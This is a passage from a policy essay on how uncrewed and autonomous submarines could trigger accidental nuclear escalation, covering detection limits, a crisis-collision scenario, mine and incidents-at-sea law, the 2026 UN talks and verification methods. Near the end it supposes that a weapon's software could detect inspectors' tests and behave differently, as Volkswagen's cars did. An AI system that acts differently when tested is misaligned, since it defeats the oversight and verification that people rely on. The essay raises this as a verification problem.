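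Leaders who begin to doubt that their submarines can hide face "use it or lose it" pressure, as Baker (2024) calls it in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*. They might decide to launch as soon as warning systems report an attack, which would make false alarms more dangerous. They might give captains authority to launch in advance, in case an attack cuts communications, but headquarters might then be unable to stop a captain who mistook an accident for an attack. Sending more submarines to sea would protect the force but also lead to more encounters with the craft hunting them.

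The pressure depends on what other nuclear weapons the country has. Russia also has mobile missiles on land, while Britain's only nuclear weapons are on its submarines.

### Posen's naval war

Barry Posen, whose work on inadvertent escalation dates from the Cold War, showed how a navy could create this pressure without meaning to. His example was a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union:

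1. NATO has to ship troops and supplies across the Atlantic, where Soviet attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, can sink them.
2. The US Navy sails north to destroy the attack submarines near their bases instead of waiting for them beside the convoys.
3. The Soviet Union keeps many of its missile submarines in the same northern waters and uses attack submarines, ships and aircraft to guard them.
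4. American captains sink some missile submarines by mistake, because a faint contact could be either kind. They also sink the guards, which exposes the missile submarines that remain.
5. Soviet leaders see their second-strike force shrinking. They cannot tell whether the Americans intend this, and it would be risky to assume that they don't.

Nobody in this sequence has decided to attack Soviet nuclear forces, but Soviet leaders would have good reason to think somebody had.

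*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a study of whether missile submarines can survive, recounts that the US Navy's Maritime Strategy of 1986 openly called for attacks on Soviet missile submarines throughout a war, so some of the escalation would have been deliberate. The navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, and in peacetime they often followed Soviet missile submarines from port. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

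This trailing is evidence that threats to missile submarines do not always cause panic. The CIA judged in the 1970s that the Soviet navy knew of American proposals to trail its submarines, and no war followed. But most Soviet warheads were on land, and the two countries were at peace, whereas Posen was describing a war in which submarines were already being lost.

### Shared systems and China

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extended the argument from weapons to the systems that control them in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Many satellites, radars and radio stations serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A shore transmitter that sends orders to attack submarines may also send them to missile submarines. If an enemy destroyed the transmitter to win a conventional battle, the owner might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.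 The owner might also act sooner because it feared losing the ability to send a launch order.

Uncrewed craft could cause alarm without sinking anything. Russia and China are placing hydrophones on the seabed to detect intruders near their missile submarines. If an uncrewed vehicle cut the cable to those hydrophones, their owner would be unable to hear intruders approaching, and officers ashore might not know whether a vehicle, a trawler's anchor or an electrical fault had caused the failure.

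In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge applied the argument to a war between China and the United States. American forces would want to destroy China's attack submarines, naval bases, air defences and conventional missiles, and the communications that connect them. Many of these targets also support or protect China's nuclear forces. Talmadge concluded that China might see limited nuclear use as its least bad option, despite its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The danger would depend on both the damage and what Chinese leaders believed about American aims.

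Two developments weaken Talmadge's case. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that Chinese experts were largely confident that a conventional war would not turn nuclear, although confident leaders may take fewer precautions. China's arsenal has also grown, from fewer than 300 warheads when Talmadge wrote to about 600 in 2025, with hundreds of new missile silos, so losing a submarine would now remove a smaller share of its force. David Logan, whom Stefanick quotes, still advises the United States to consider limiting its hunt for Chinese missile submarines, even if that means giving up some conventional advantage.

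### Mistaking one kind of submarine for another

Rear Admiral Brookes (2026) told a US congressional commission that China has six missile submarines, at least two nuclear-powered submarines that carry guided missiles, and more than 50 diesel-electric boats. China also has nuclear-powered attack submarines. If all types are equally likely to be at sea and equally easy to hear, a hunter that detects a Chinese submarine without knowing its type has roughly a one in ten chance of having found one of the six missile submarines.

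In a war, American uncrewed submarines might have permission to attack any enemy submarine except missile submarines. If their classifier mistook a missile submarine for another kind 5% of the time, and they met each of the enemy's six missile submarines once, the chance of attacking at least one would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. With three meetings each, it would be about 60%. Both figures assume independent errors, but submarines of one class sound alike, so a flaw in the classifier could expose all six to attack.

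The hypothetical release conditions for the vehicle in the strait would not have prevented an attack on a missile submarine, since they required only a "hostile submarine". A navy could also require the craft to be confident that a contact is not a missile submarine. But an enemy who learned of this rule could protect its attack submarines by making them sound like missile submarines.

Decoys add another risk. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises the Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle with a range of 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. An armed uncrewed craft might correctly spare the missile submarine but fire at the decoy, and Russian officers would still hear a torpedo running in the waters where their missile submarines hide.

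Human crews can make the same mistakes, but uncrewed craft could allow many more encounters. The National Security Policy Center's *Uncrewed and Undersea* counts at least five Chinese models of extra-large uncrewed submarine in service or development, and lists submarine hunting among their intended missions. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to the same commission, warned that China could lead in fielding new undersea equipment because it has more industrial capacity and is more tolerant of imperfect systems.

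### Whether the sea is becoming transparent

Uncrewed craft can threaten missile submarines only if they can find them. In September 2025 an article from City St George's, a London university, argued that networks of intelligent machines would make it harder for even the quietest submarine to stay undetected. Baker thinks uncrewed craft will eventually be able to track American missile submarines.

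Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Bruce Jones and David Victor, takes the opposite view and describes the seas as "far from transparent" for now. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary, they argue that the physics of water sharply limits "kill webs", in which AI connects many sensors and weapons, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. These limits are a serious problem for drone swarms, because the drones have to share what they detect.

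Detection ranges are also evidence against the claim of transparency. Stefanick cites these estimates. The sonar figures come from a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, which is 250 km wide and lies between Okinawa and Miyako Island in Japan.

| Sensor | Range or coverage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar towed by a ship, against a slow submarine | 1 to 6 km | Quiet target, noisy sea |
| Large seabed sonar, against a slow submarine | 5 to 63 km | Fixed in place, and an enemy can jam it or attack its cables |
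| Magnetic sensor | About 1 km | Signal falls with the cube of the distance |
| Laser on a satellite | Upper layers of the sea | Clouds and decoys |
| Radar on a satellite | Surface traces of a submarine's movement | Very weak signal from a slow, deep submarine |

Some researchers claim that quantum magnetic sensors could detect a submarine 6 km away. At that distance the signal is 216 times weaker than at 1 km, and a decoy that imitated the submarine's magnetic field would easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

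Even when a sonar's capabilities are known, its detection range varies. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and a small change in direction there can weaken a sound a hundredfold or more. Stefanick notes that such variations can affect detection range more than decades of work on quieter submarines.

In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, lasers, new acoustic sensors and AI as ways to detect nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). Sanchez concluded that quantum and acoustic sensors would not overcome the present limits, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. Only AI that processes passive sonar signals looked promising. In the published study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Sanchez calls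 the gains from such AI "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely.

Navies are already testing AI-powered sonar, a promising way to find submarines. The US Navy tried it against submarines during the Rim of the Pacific exercise in 2026, according to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026). Chinese researchers claim that their AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, the South China Morning Post reports. Their system uses sonar buoys that helicopters drop, so it needs aircraft overhead and a rough idea of where to look. China could use it near its own coast to protect its missile submarines from American attack submarines, but would find it much harder to use in the middle of the Pacific.

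The sceptics have the stronger argument today. The physics they rely on is more certain than their forecasts, which depend on how fast engineering advances, and AI may speed that up. The Naval Submarine League expects America's new Columbia-class missile submarines to serve until 2080, much further ahead than anyone can sensibly predict.

### Search and pursuit by uncrewed craft

Stefanick calculates how long a search might take in a bastion, a stretch of sea near home where a navy protects its missile submarines. Russia's and China's bastions each cover about 3 million square kilometres. In the example, ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines and know which fifth of the bastion each one is in. Each attack submarine can hear any missile submarine within 10 km on either side and moves at 10 km an hour, so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour.

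If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find them all within 63 days. A moving submarine can enter waters the hunters have just left, so the chance of finding it after time *t* is about 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time for one complete sweep. That chance reaches 63% after one sweep and 95% after three, which take about 180 days. These assumptions favour the hunters because they leave out false alarms, decoys and defenders.

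Large numbers of uncrewed craft could shorten the search. By the same formula, 1,000 vehicles that each heard perfectly out to 2 km and moved at 9.3 km an hour would reach 95% in about ten days. One large vehicle might be able to run that long, since a Chinese naval study estimated its range at that speed as 2,780 km, or about 12 days. However, the journey there and back would use up much of that range. A swarm this size would be far larger than any present fleet, but it is physically possible.

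A swarm of 1,000 vehicles would have to cope with false alarms. If each vehicle checked for a submarine once a minute and was wrong once in 10,000 checks, the swarm would raise 144 false alarms a day. The defenders would also be searching for the vehicles. If they detect a given vehicle at an average rate *a*, and that vehicle detects missile submarines at an average rate *b*, the chance that they find it before it finds a submarine is *a*/(*a* + *b*). They can raise *a* by adding hydrophones near their own coast, where power and repairs are close at hand. They would probably find some of the vehicles long before the swarm finished its search, and might reasonably conclude that their enemy was preparing to destroy their nuclear force.

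Following a submarine is harder still. A vehicle that uses only passive sonar has to keep manoeuvring to estimate the submarine's distance. At 19 km an hour, the vehicle in the Chinese study would run out of energy after 560 km, or about 29 hours. A missile submarine could therefore outlast it by speeding up for little more than a day, although the submarine would make more noise at the higher speed.

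Vehicles could take turns following the submarine, but none would know where it will go next. Stefanick assumes that each vehicle can signal another 10 km away, though signalling that far already risks detection. Covering 10 million square kilometres at that spacing would take about 100,000 vehicles, plus others in transit or under repair. Baker suggests that vehicles could use underwater stations for energy and data or surface to send reports. That would help with mapping and surveillance, but a vehicle that leaves to report is likely to lose the submarine.

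Trailing drones currently pose little threat to American missile submarines, which patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. Russian and Chinese missile submarines are more exposed because they patrol smaller areas near home, but they are also better protected there. Stefanick expects uncrewed craft to help defend missile submarines sooner than they help hunt them.

### The submarine at Novorossiysk

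In December 2025, Ukraine used an underwater drone to strike a submarine moored at Novorossiysk, a port on the Black Sea. The strike is good evidence that an uncrewed craft can get into a defended harbour, but almost no evidence that one can find a submarine in open water. In Stefanick's example, the hunters have to search 600,000 square kilometres for each missile submarine.

Missile submarines have to return to harbour. Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*, calls them "practically invulnerable" in the deep ocean but "sitting ducks" in port or on the surface nearby. The US Navy is looking for ways to protect them from mines, rockets and drone swarms as they enter and leave port. Stefanick assumes that about half of Russia's missile submarines and five of China's eight planned ones would be at sea in a crisis, which would leave the rest in port.

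Attack and missile submarines often share a base, as on the Chinese island of Hainan. An uncrewed craft could lay mines outside such a base to trap attack submarines, and a mine could sink a missile submarine instead. Stefanick thinks minelaying is a more plausible job for uncrewed craft than long-distance trailing. Minelaying is therefore more likely than a hunt in the open ocean to lead to the mistake Posen describes.

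### A collision during a crisis

In this invented scenario, countries A and B are in a tense dispute but not at war. B has two missile submarines at sea. A has sent an uncrewed craft to wait outside B's naval base and follow attack submarines. The craft misidentifies a departing missile submarine as an attack submarine and follows it. On the third day, the submarine makes a routine turn to listen for anything behind it. Because the craft has miscalculated the distance, it hits the submarine's stern.

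| Time | Submarine's crew | B's headquarters | A's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | Hear a bang and feel the propeller shaking | Know nothing | Know nothing |
| 03:30 | Suspect debris, another submarine or a torpedo that failed to explode | Know nothing | Know nothing |
| 05:00 | Raise a mast and report the damage | Learn that something hit one of their two submarines | Detect a radio signal but don't know why it was sent |
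| 06:00 | Head home, making more noise than usual | Call the other submarine and get no reply | See B's ships and aircraft leaving in a hurry |
| 12:00 | Meet an escort | Find a piece of A's craft caught in the stern | Notice that their craft has missed its scheduled report |

The second submarine routinely stays silent because replying would reveal its position, but B would hear the same silence if A had sunk it. B's leaders therefore cannot rule out an attack on both submarines. If they ask A at 06:00, A's officers may honestly deny trailing a missile submarine, since they ordered their craft to follow attack submarines, but six hours later the wreckage makes that denial look like a lie.

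Real collisions have caused similar confusion. In February 2009 the British missile submarine *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic. France first said that its submarine had probably hit a shipping container, and the public learned what had happened about ten days later. In 1992 a Russian attack submarine hit the American *Baton Rouge* off Murmansk. Neither collision led to fighting, but Britain and France are allies, and relations between the United States and Russia were unusually good in 1992.

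If A's craft is armed, it might classify the submarine's turn as the start of an attack and fire. The sound of the explosion would reach hydrophones 1,000 km away in about 11 minutes, so both navies might hear it before either knew what had exploded. B would not expect a message from its submarine and could not quickly confirm that the submarine had sunk. When the Argentine submarine *San Juan* disappeared in November 2017, distant hydrophones recorded the event the same day. The navy announced eight days later that the recording was linked to the submarine, and searchers took a year to find the wreck.

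B's leaders might also suspect an attack without evidence of one. After the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, senior Russian officers blamed a collision with a NATO submarine. Investigators later found that torpedo fuel had exploded on board. Russia did not retaliate, although American submarines had been watching the exercise *Kursk* was taking part in.

A nuclear launch in these first hours seems very unlikely, provided B has other weapons that would survive an attack. B would more likely send its remaining missile submarines to sea, attack any foreign craft it found near them, and give its captains more freedom to defend themselves. Those steps would put more armed vessels into the same waters while A was still trying to find out what its craft had done.

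### Poseidon and Haeil

Russia's Poseidon and North Korea's Haeil are uncrewed underwater vehicles that the two countries say can carry nuclear weapons. Both vehicles are meant to attack an enemy's coast, not to hunt missile submarines.

Poseidon is a very large, nuclear-powered torpedo, and the submarine *Belgorod* was built to launch it. In October 2025 President Putin announced a test in which its reactor had run. O'Connor reports that in July 2026 Putin said work had reached its "final stage" and Poseidon would soon be ready to go "on combat alert", which implies it was not yet in service. Russia has not publicly explained who could order a launch, whether the vehicle can receive messages on the way or what it would do if it lost its route. Claims that it could flood a coast with a radioactive wave come mainly from Russian media and have little independent support.

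Russia's Poseidon torpedo adds little to the country's ability to strike back, because American defences could not stop Russia's existing missiles. It could also cause a new kind of accident. It would be very loud at full speed, and a navy that heard it during a test could not tell from the sound whether it carried a warhead. Its long journey would at least leave time to ask Moscow whether it was armed.

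North Korea's claims are harder to check. It displayed its Haeil drone at a parade in 2023 and announced another test in January 2024. State media had earlier claimed that one version travelled 1,000 km in about 71 hours, an average of 14 km an hour. South Korea's military said North Korea had probably exaggerated its results. Nobody outside the country has confirmed that Haeil carries a working nuclear warhead, and its command arrangements are unknown.

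At the claimed speed, Haeil would take about a day and a half to reach a port 500 km away. A government that wanted it to arrive at the start of a war would have to launch it, or place it near the target, while peace was still possible. If the crisis then ended, Haeil could pose the same recall problem as Poseidon.

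## Rules and design choices meant to stop an accident becoming a war

Nobody can recall a torpedo that has no receiver, but engineers can build one that disarms itself. Governments first agreed to require this kind of safeguard in 1907, for sea mines, which keep working after their owner loses control of them.

### The 1907 mine convention

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies mined the waters off northern China, and many of the mines broke loose. China's delegate at the Hague peace conference of 1907 said the mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese people on fishing and coastal trading boats.

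The convention that followed covers "automatic submarine contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and an unanchored one within an hour after whoever laid it loses control of it. A torpedo must become harmless if it misses. Governments must also take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping, announce danger zones as soon as military needs allow, and clear their mines after the war. A moored mine can meet the rule with a simple switch held closed by the pull of the cable. If the cable breaks, the switch opens and disconnects the detonator.

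The convention did little to restrain navies in the two world wars. It applied only if every country in a war had joined, and Russia never did. It banned mining an enemy's coast only when the sole aim was to stop merchant ships, and a navy could claim another aim. A German ship mined the sea off Suffolk on the first day of Britain's war in August 1914, and the cruiser *Amphion* hit one of the mines and sank the next morning. In 1918 the Americans and British laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway. By 1939 Germany had magnetic mines, which the convention did not cover because they explode without contact. The rule that mines must become harmless when they break their moorings has not worked reliably either. In 2022 live contact mines drifted across the Black Sea to Turkey and Romania, and one damaged a Romanian minesweeper. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the drifting mines.

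The same principles have been more effective in court. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, a strait off Albania, killing 44 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, and Britain sued Albania instead of going to war. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned ships. The 1907 convention did not apply in peacetime, so the court relied on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". By the same reasoning, a government that sends an armed autonomous submarine into a busy strait in peacetime probably already has a duty to warn ships about it. But Britain waited more than 40 years for its compensation, so the ruling is a weak deterrent.

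### Limits built into the craft

A designer or commander can make a false release less likely in several ways. The settings in this table are invented, as is the original patrol.

| Limit | Effect in the strait | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area: no armed vehicles in straits or shipping lanes | The vehicle is somewhere else | Navies most want to watch these waters | An unarmed vehicle can watch them |
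| Time: permission to fire ends after 24 hours | The contact appears in the 31st hour, too late | The vehicle is harmless for most of its patrol | In peacetime the navy loses very little |
| Target type: torpedo cannot rise above 40 metres | The torpedo passes under the survey ship | A submarine near the surface escapes | Crewed forces can find it more easily there |
| Human confirmation before each shot | An officer who knows that tension has eased can refuse | Asking for approval reveals the vehicle's position | With no crew aboard, exposure risks only equipment |
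| Expiry of orders after six hours | The last order is eleven hours old, so the torpedoes lock | An enemy can disarm the vehicle by jamming | The vehicle can still observe and leave |
| Independent testing | Testers play the classifier recordings of survey ships | Outsiders learn secrets, and updates take longer | The testers can work for the same government |

Most of these objections are much weaker in peacetime than in war. A navy could therefore load strict limits by default and relax them only when its government decides to, but a government is most likely to relax them in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most damage. Engineers could slow this process by making some limits physical. If a technician had to remove a depth stop from the torpedo in port, nobody could relax that limit by radio, but the navy would also take longer to prepare for a real attack.

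*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes how militaries restrict autonomous weapons today. Militaries generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and almost all have an operator who supervises them and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and the ICRC calls their humanitarian consequences unacceptable. An armed autonomous submarine out of contact would also be unsupervised, and unlike a mine, it would move around.

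A 2020 study by the ICRC and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recommended combining limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings (such as exclusion zones) and human supervision. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military blog Grounded Curiosity, argues that earlier human input cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. By that standard, no list of release conditions is enough by itself, and a vehicle that cannot reach its commanders should not fire. This rule would be very restrictive for a navy at war, but in peacetime it is the most reliable one available, provided that the officer who confirms the shot has information the classifier lacks.

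Independent testing is the safeguard most exposed to budget cuts. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office by about half, shortly before the military began to buy autonomous craft in large numbers.

The effects of measures that act on different steps multiply. In the invented chain from an accident to a war, if governments halved the rate of false releases, the chance that officials read the harm as deliberate, and the chance of hasty retaliation, the annual risk would fall to an eighth. It would drop from 0.15% to about 0.02% in calm conditions and from 4.9% to about 0.6% in a crisis. The crisis figure assumes that the measures still work in a crisis, which is doubtful for some of them.

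### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s Soviet and American warships often shadowed each other at close range, aimed their guns at the other side and manoeuvred to force it to turn away. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. It also arranged for naval officers from both countries to meet every year to go through complaints. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than before the agreement.

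The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement probably worked because both navies had crews to protect and their officers could discuss complaints quietly. It did not settle disputes about who may sail where. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed but the United States said its ships had a right to cross.

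The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is similar but voluntary. More than 20 navies, including those of China and the United States, approved it at Qingdao in 2014. It gives ships standard radio phrases and advises them not to aim fire-control radars or weapons at each other. It was written for navies, so it did not cover the Chinese coast guard crews who confronted Filipino sailors at Second Thomas Shoal in 2024.

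Neither text fits uncrewed craft well. The 1972 agreement defines aircraft as "manned", and its rules do not cover how submarines behave underwater. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports the view of Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that existing rules either leave out uncrewed craft or require precautions they cannot take, such as posting lookouts. Lawyers could extend the definitions quite easily. It would be harder to replace the incentive a captain has to keep his distance, which is to protect his own crew.

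### Hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly the two leaders could exchange messages. It carried text so that neither side would have to rely on hurried interpretation of speech. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders that the aircraft were going to help a damaged ship. Soviet forces nearby might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war.

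The usual objection to hotlines is that they are useless if the other side doesn't answer. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse because it has not yet decided what to say, or because answering would look like forgiveness. A hotline may still be worth having, because it costs almost nothing and even an unanswered offer to explain may make the other side less sure that it was attacked.

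Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing, but the owner of the autonomous submarine in the strait learned of the sinking from the other country and could only have answered that it did not yet know what had happened. To be useful, the call would need to come with an action the other side could see, such as the owner ordering every vehicle it could reach to surface.

### An agreement for autonomous craft

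In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under it, governments would agree in advance how their autonomous craft should behave when they meet other forces. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous craft and declaring some areas off limits to them.

Rules for autonomous craft have to be more exact than rules for captains, since a program cannot interpret "keep well clear" unless someone supplies a distance. Once both sides have loaded the same distance, the craft should apply it consistently. The agreement could also include a sound that means "stop and surface". The Soviet submarine B-59 sailed before the US Navy had announced its signal, but an autonomous submarine could be programmed to recognize the agreed sound before it left port. The main objection is that a rival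 could interrupt any patrol by playing the sound. In peacetime the patrol would lose a few hours and perhaps some secrecy, and governments could suspend the rule in a war.

In 2024, Shugart tested proposals of this kind in a tabletop exercise he designed with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. In the scenario, set six years ahead, China pressed its claims in disputed waters and airspace, and the United States sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft, some remotely controlled and some running on AI. The options ranged from an American statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China.

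The experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Shugart gave three reasons, according to Breaking Defense. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on China. And there should be fewer accidents if only one side's craft behave unpredictably than if both do.

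Shugart's first reason partly weakens the third. If the navy would program its craft safely anyway, a declaration does not make the craft any safer. It does tell Chinese officers the rules, which makes it easier for them to distinguish an American malfunction from an American attack. The conclusion is also the judgement of a group of experts, not a measurement of what Chinese officers would do.

However, the simple model of automatic replies supports the case for a unilateral limit. If the United States limited every automatic reply to half the strength of the attack, the exchange would fade unless the other side answered each attack with one at least twice as strong. An opponent who knew the limit could expect a weaker automatic reply, but commanders could still order a stronger response after they had found out what happened.

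### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. Their statement did not define control or mention inspections or uncrewed craft with conventional weapons, so it would not have stopped the torpedo in the strait. It could help prevent accidental war only at the last step, after a machine's mistake has started a fight, if it has kept a government from setting its nuclear forces to respond automatically.

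Critics say the statement is worth little because no nuclear power admits to wanting a machine to decide, and because software can influence a decision even when a person formally makes it. Its defenders can reply that China had not made this commitment jointly with Washington before, and that a shared principle gives officials a starting point. A more specific promise might adopt the rule of positive control used for bombers, under which no weapon proceeds to its target without a valid human order.

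The American position is the most detailed. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people involved in nuclear decisions, and in December 2024 Congress wrote into law that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. China's commitment is the Lima statement. Russia is not known to have made an equivalent promise, although American officials publicly asked it to in May 2024. The United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that the UN General Assembly adopted in late 2025. Those votes do not mean that either country supports automated launch, and the United States says it already keeps people in control. No treaty on the subject yet binds the United States, China or Russia.

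A 1971 agreement requires the United States and Russia to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Extending that duty to conventional accidents near nuclear forces, such as an uncrewed craft colliding with a missile submarine, would address the risk of accidental war more directly than a promise about launch decisions. Navies would object that these notifications reveal where their craft operate.

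### The UN talks of 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2023, the member states told an expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from it, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

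The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The armed vehicle in the strait fits this description. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording is looser. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several craft may fire, so it is not always possible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon.

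In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text good enough to start treaty negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress made. On the day the group finished, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were already doubtful.

The decision fell to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was cut back. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening other delegations had put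 all its operative wording in brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will decide whether the instrument is binding only after drafting it. The presiding Swiss ambassador called this a "significant step forward". KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen less favourably. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations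 to start by the end of 2026. A single government can still block a binding text in 2028, so a CCW treaty before the end of the decade looks unlikely.

### Ban, regulation or voluntary rules

Few governments or campaigners in these talks want to ban all autonomous weapons, which include the guns that defend ships against missiles. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes him asking governments to act "before it is too late". Supporters of a ban think it is easier to keep a weapon out of arsenals than to remove it. Their best precedent is the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before any army had widely used them.

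Supporters of regulation accept some autonomous weapons but want to restrict them. The ICRC (2026) wants both regulation and bans much like Türk's. For the weapons it would not ban, it asks for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, with effective supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon. It would allow them only where civilians are absent. It argues that the laws of war already imply such limits, and that developers and commanders need to know exactly what those limits are.

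The United States prefers voluntary norms because willing countries can adopt them quickly, without waiting for Russia and China. It launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and representatives of more than 50 countries met near Washington the following year to put it into practice. Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

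These positions would affect the submarine in the strait very differently. A ban on weapons that target people would not cover it, because it was hunting a vessel. A ban on unpredictable weapons might cover it, depending on how lawyers judge a neural network that nobody can fully explain. The ICRC's rule about civilians would clearly exclude it from a busy strait. A voluntary norm would exclude it only if its owner had accepted the norm and was following it at the time.

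The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and about a dozen against, Edwards reports. But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel. Løvold argues that serious states must now pursue a treaty in another forum, where no single government has a veto. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines began that way and gained more than 160 members, though never the United States, Russia or China. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main naval powers might make such weapons less respectable, but it would not cover most of the craft that could start an accidental war.

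The CCW governs armed conflict and aims above all to protect civilians and soldiers in war, but the accident most dangerous to peace happens before a war has begun. Rules about encounters between rival forces address that problem more directly, and two rivals can agree on them without waiting for negotiations in Geneva. The case for a treaty rests mainly on protecting the people whom autonomous weapons might kill in wars that have already started.

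### What an inspector could check

Arms control has usually dealt with things that inspectors can count. Satellites can photograph a submarine at a pier, and a visitor can look into its torpedo tubes, but inspectors can't tell from the outside whether its software requires a score of 0.90 or 0.999 before it may fire. Even if the owner let them read the program, technicians could change the settings that night.

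Inspectors might instead test the vehicle's behaviour by playing it recordings of ships, but its software could be written to detect the test and behave differently. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A navy would have a stronger motive to cheat and could more easily keep outsiders away from the code.

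Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Governments would keep sealed records of how they used their weapons and share only a hash of each record. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the code, but changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can work out the contents from the code.

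A navy could apply the idea to release conditions:

1. Before the patrol, it adds a long random number to the list of conditions and calculates the hash.
2. It gives the hash to other governments, who learn nothing about the settings from it.
3. After an accident, it hands over the list and the random number, and the other governments check that they produce the same hash.

The random number is essential because a rival could otherwise find the list by trying every possibility. If each of the eight conditions had 20 plausible settings, there would be 20^8 possible lists, or about 26 billion, and an ordinary graphics card could try them all in under a minute.

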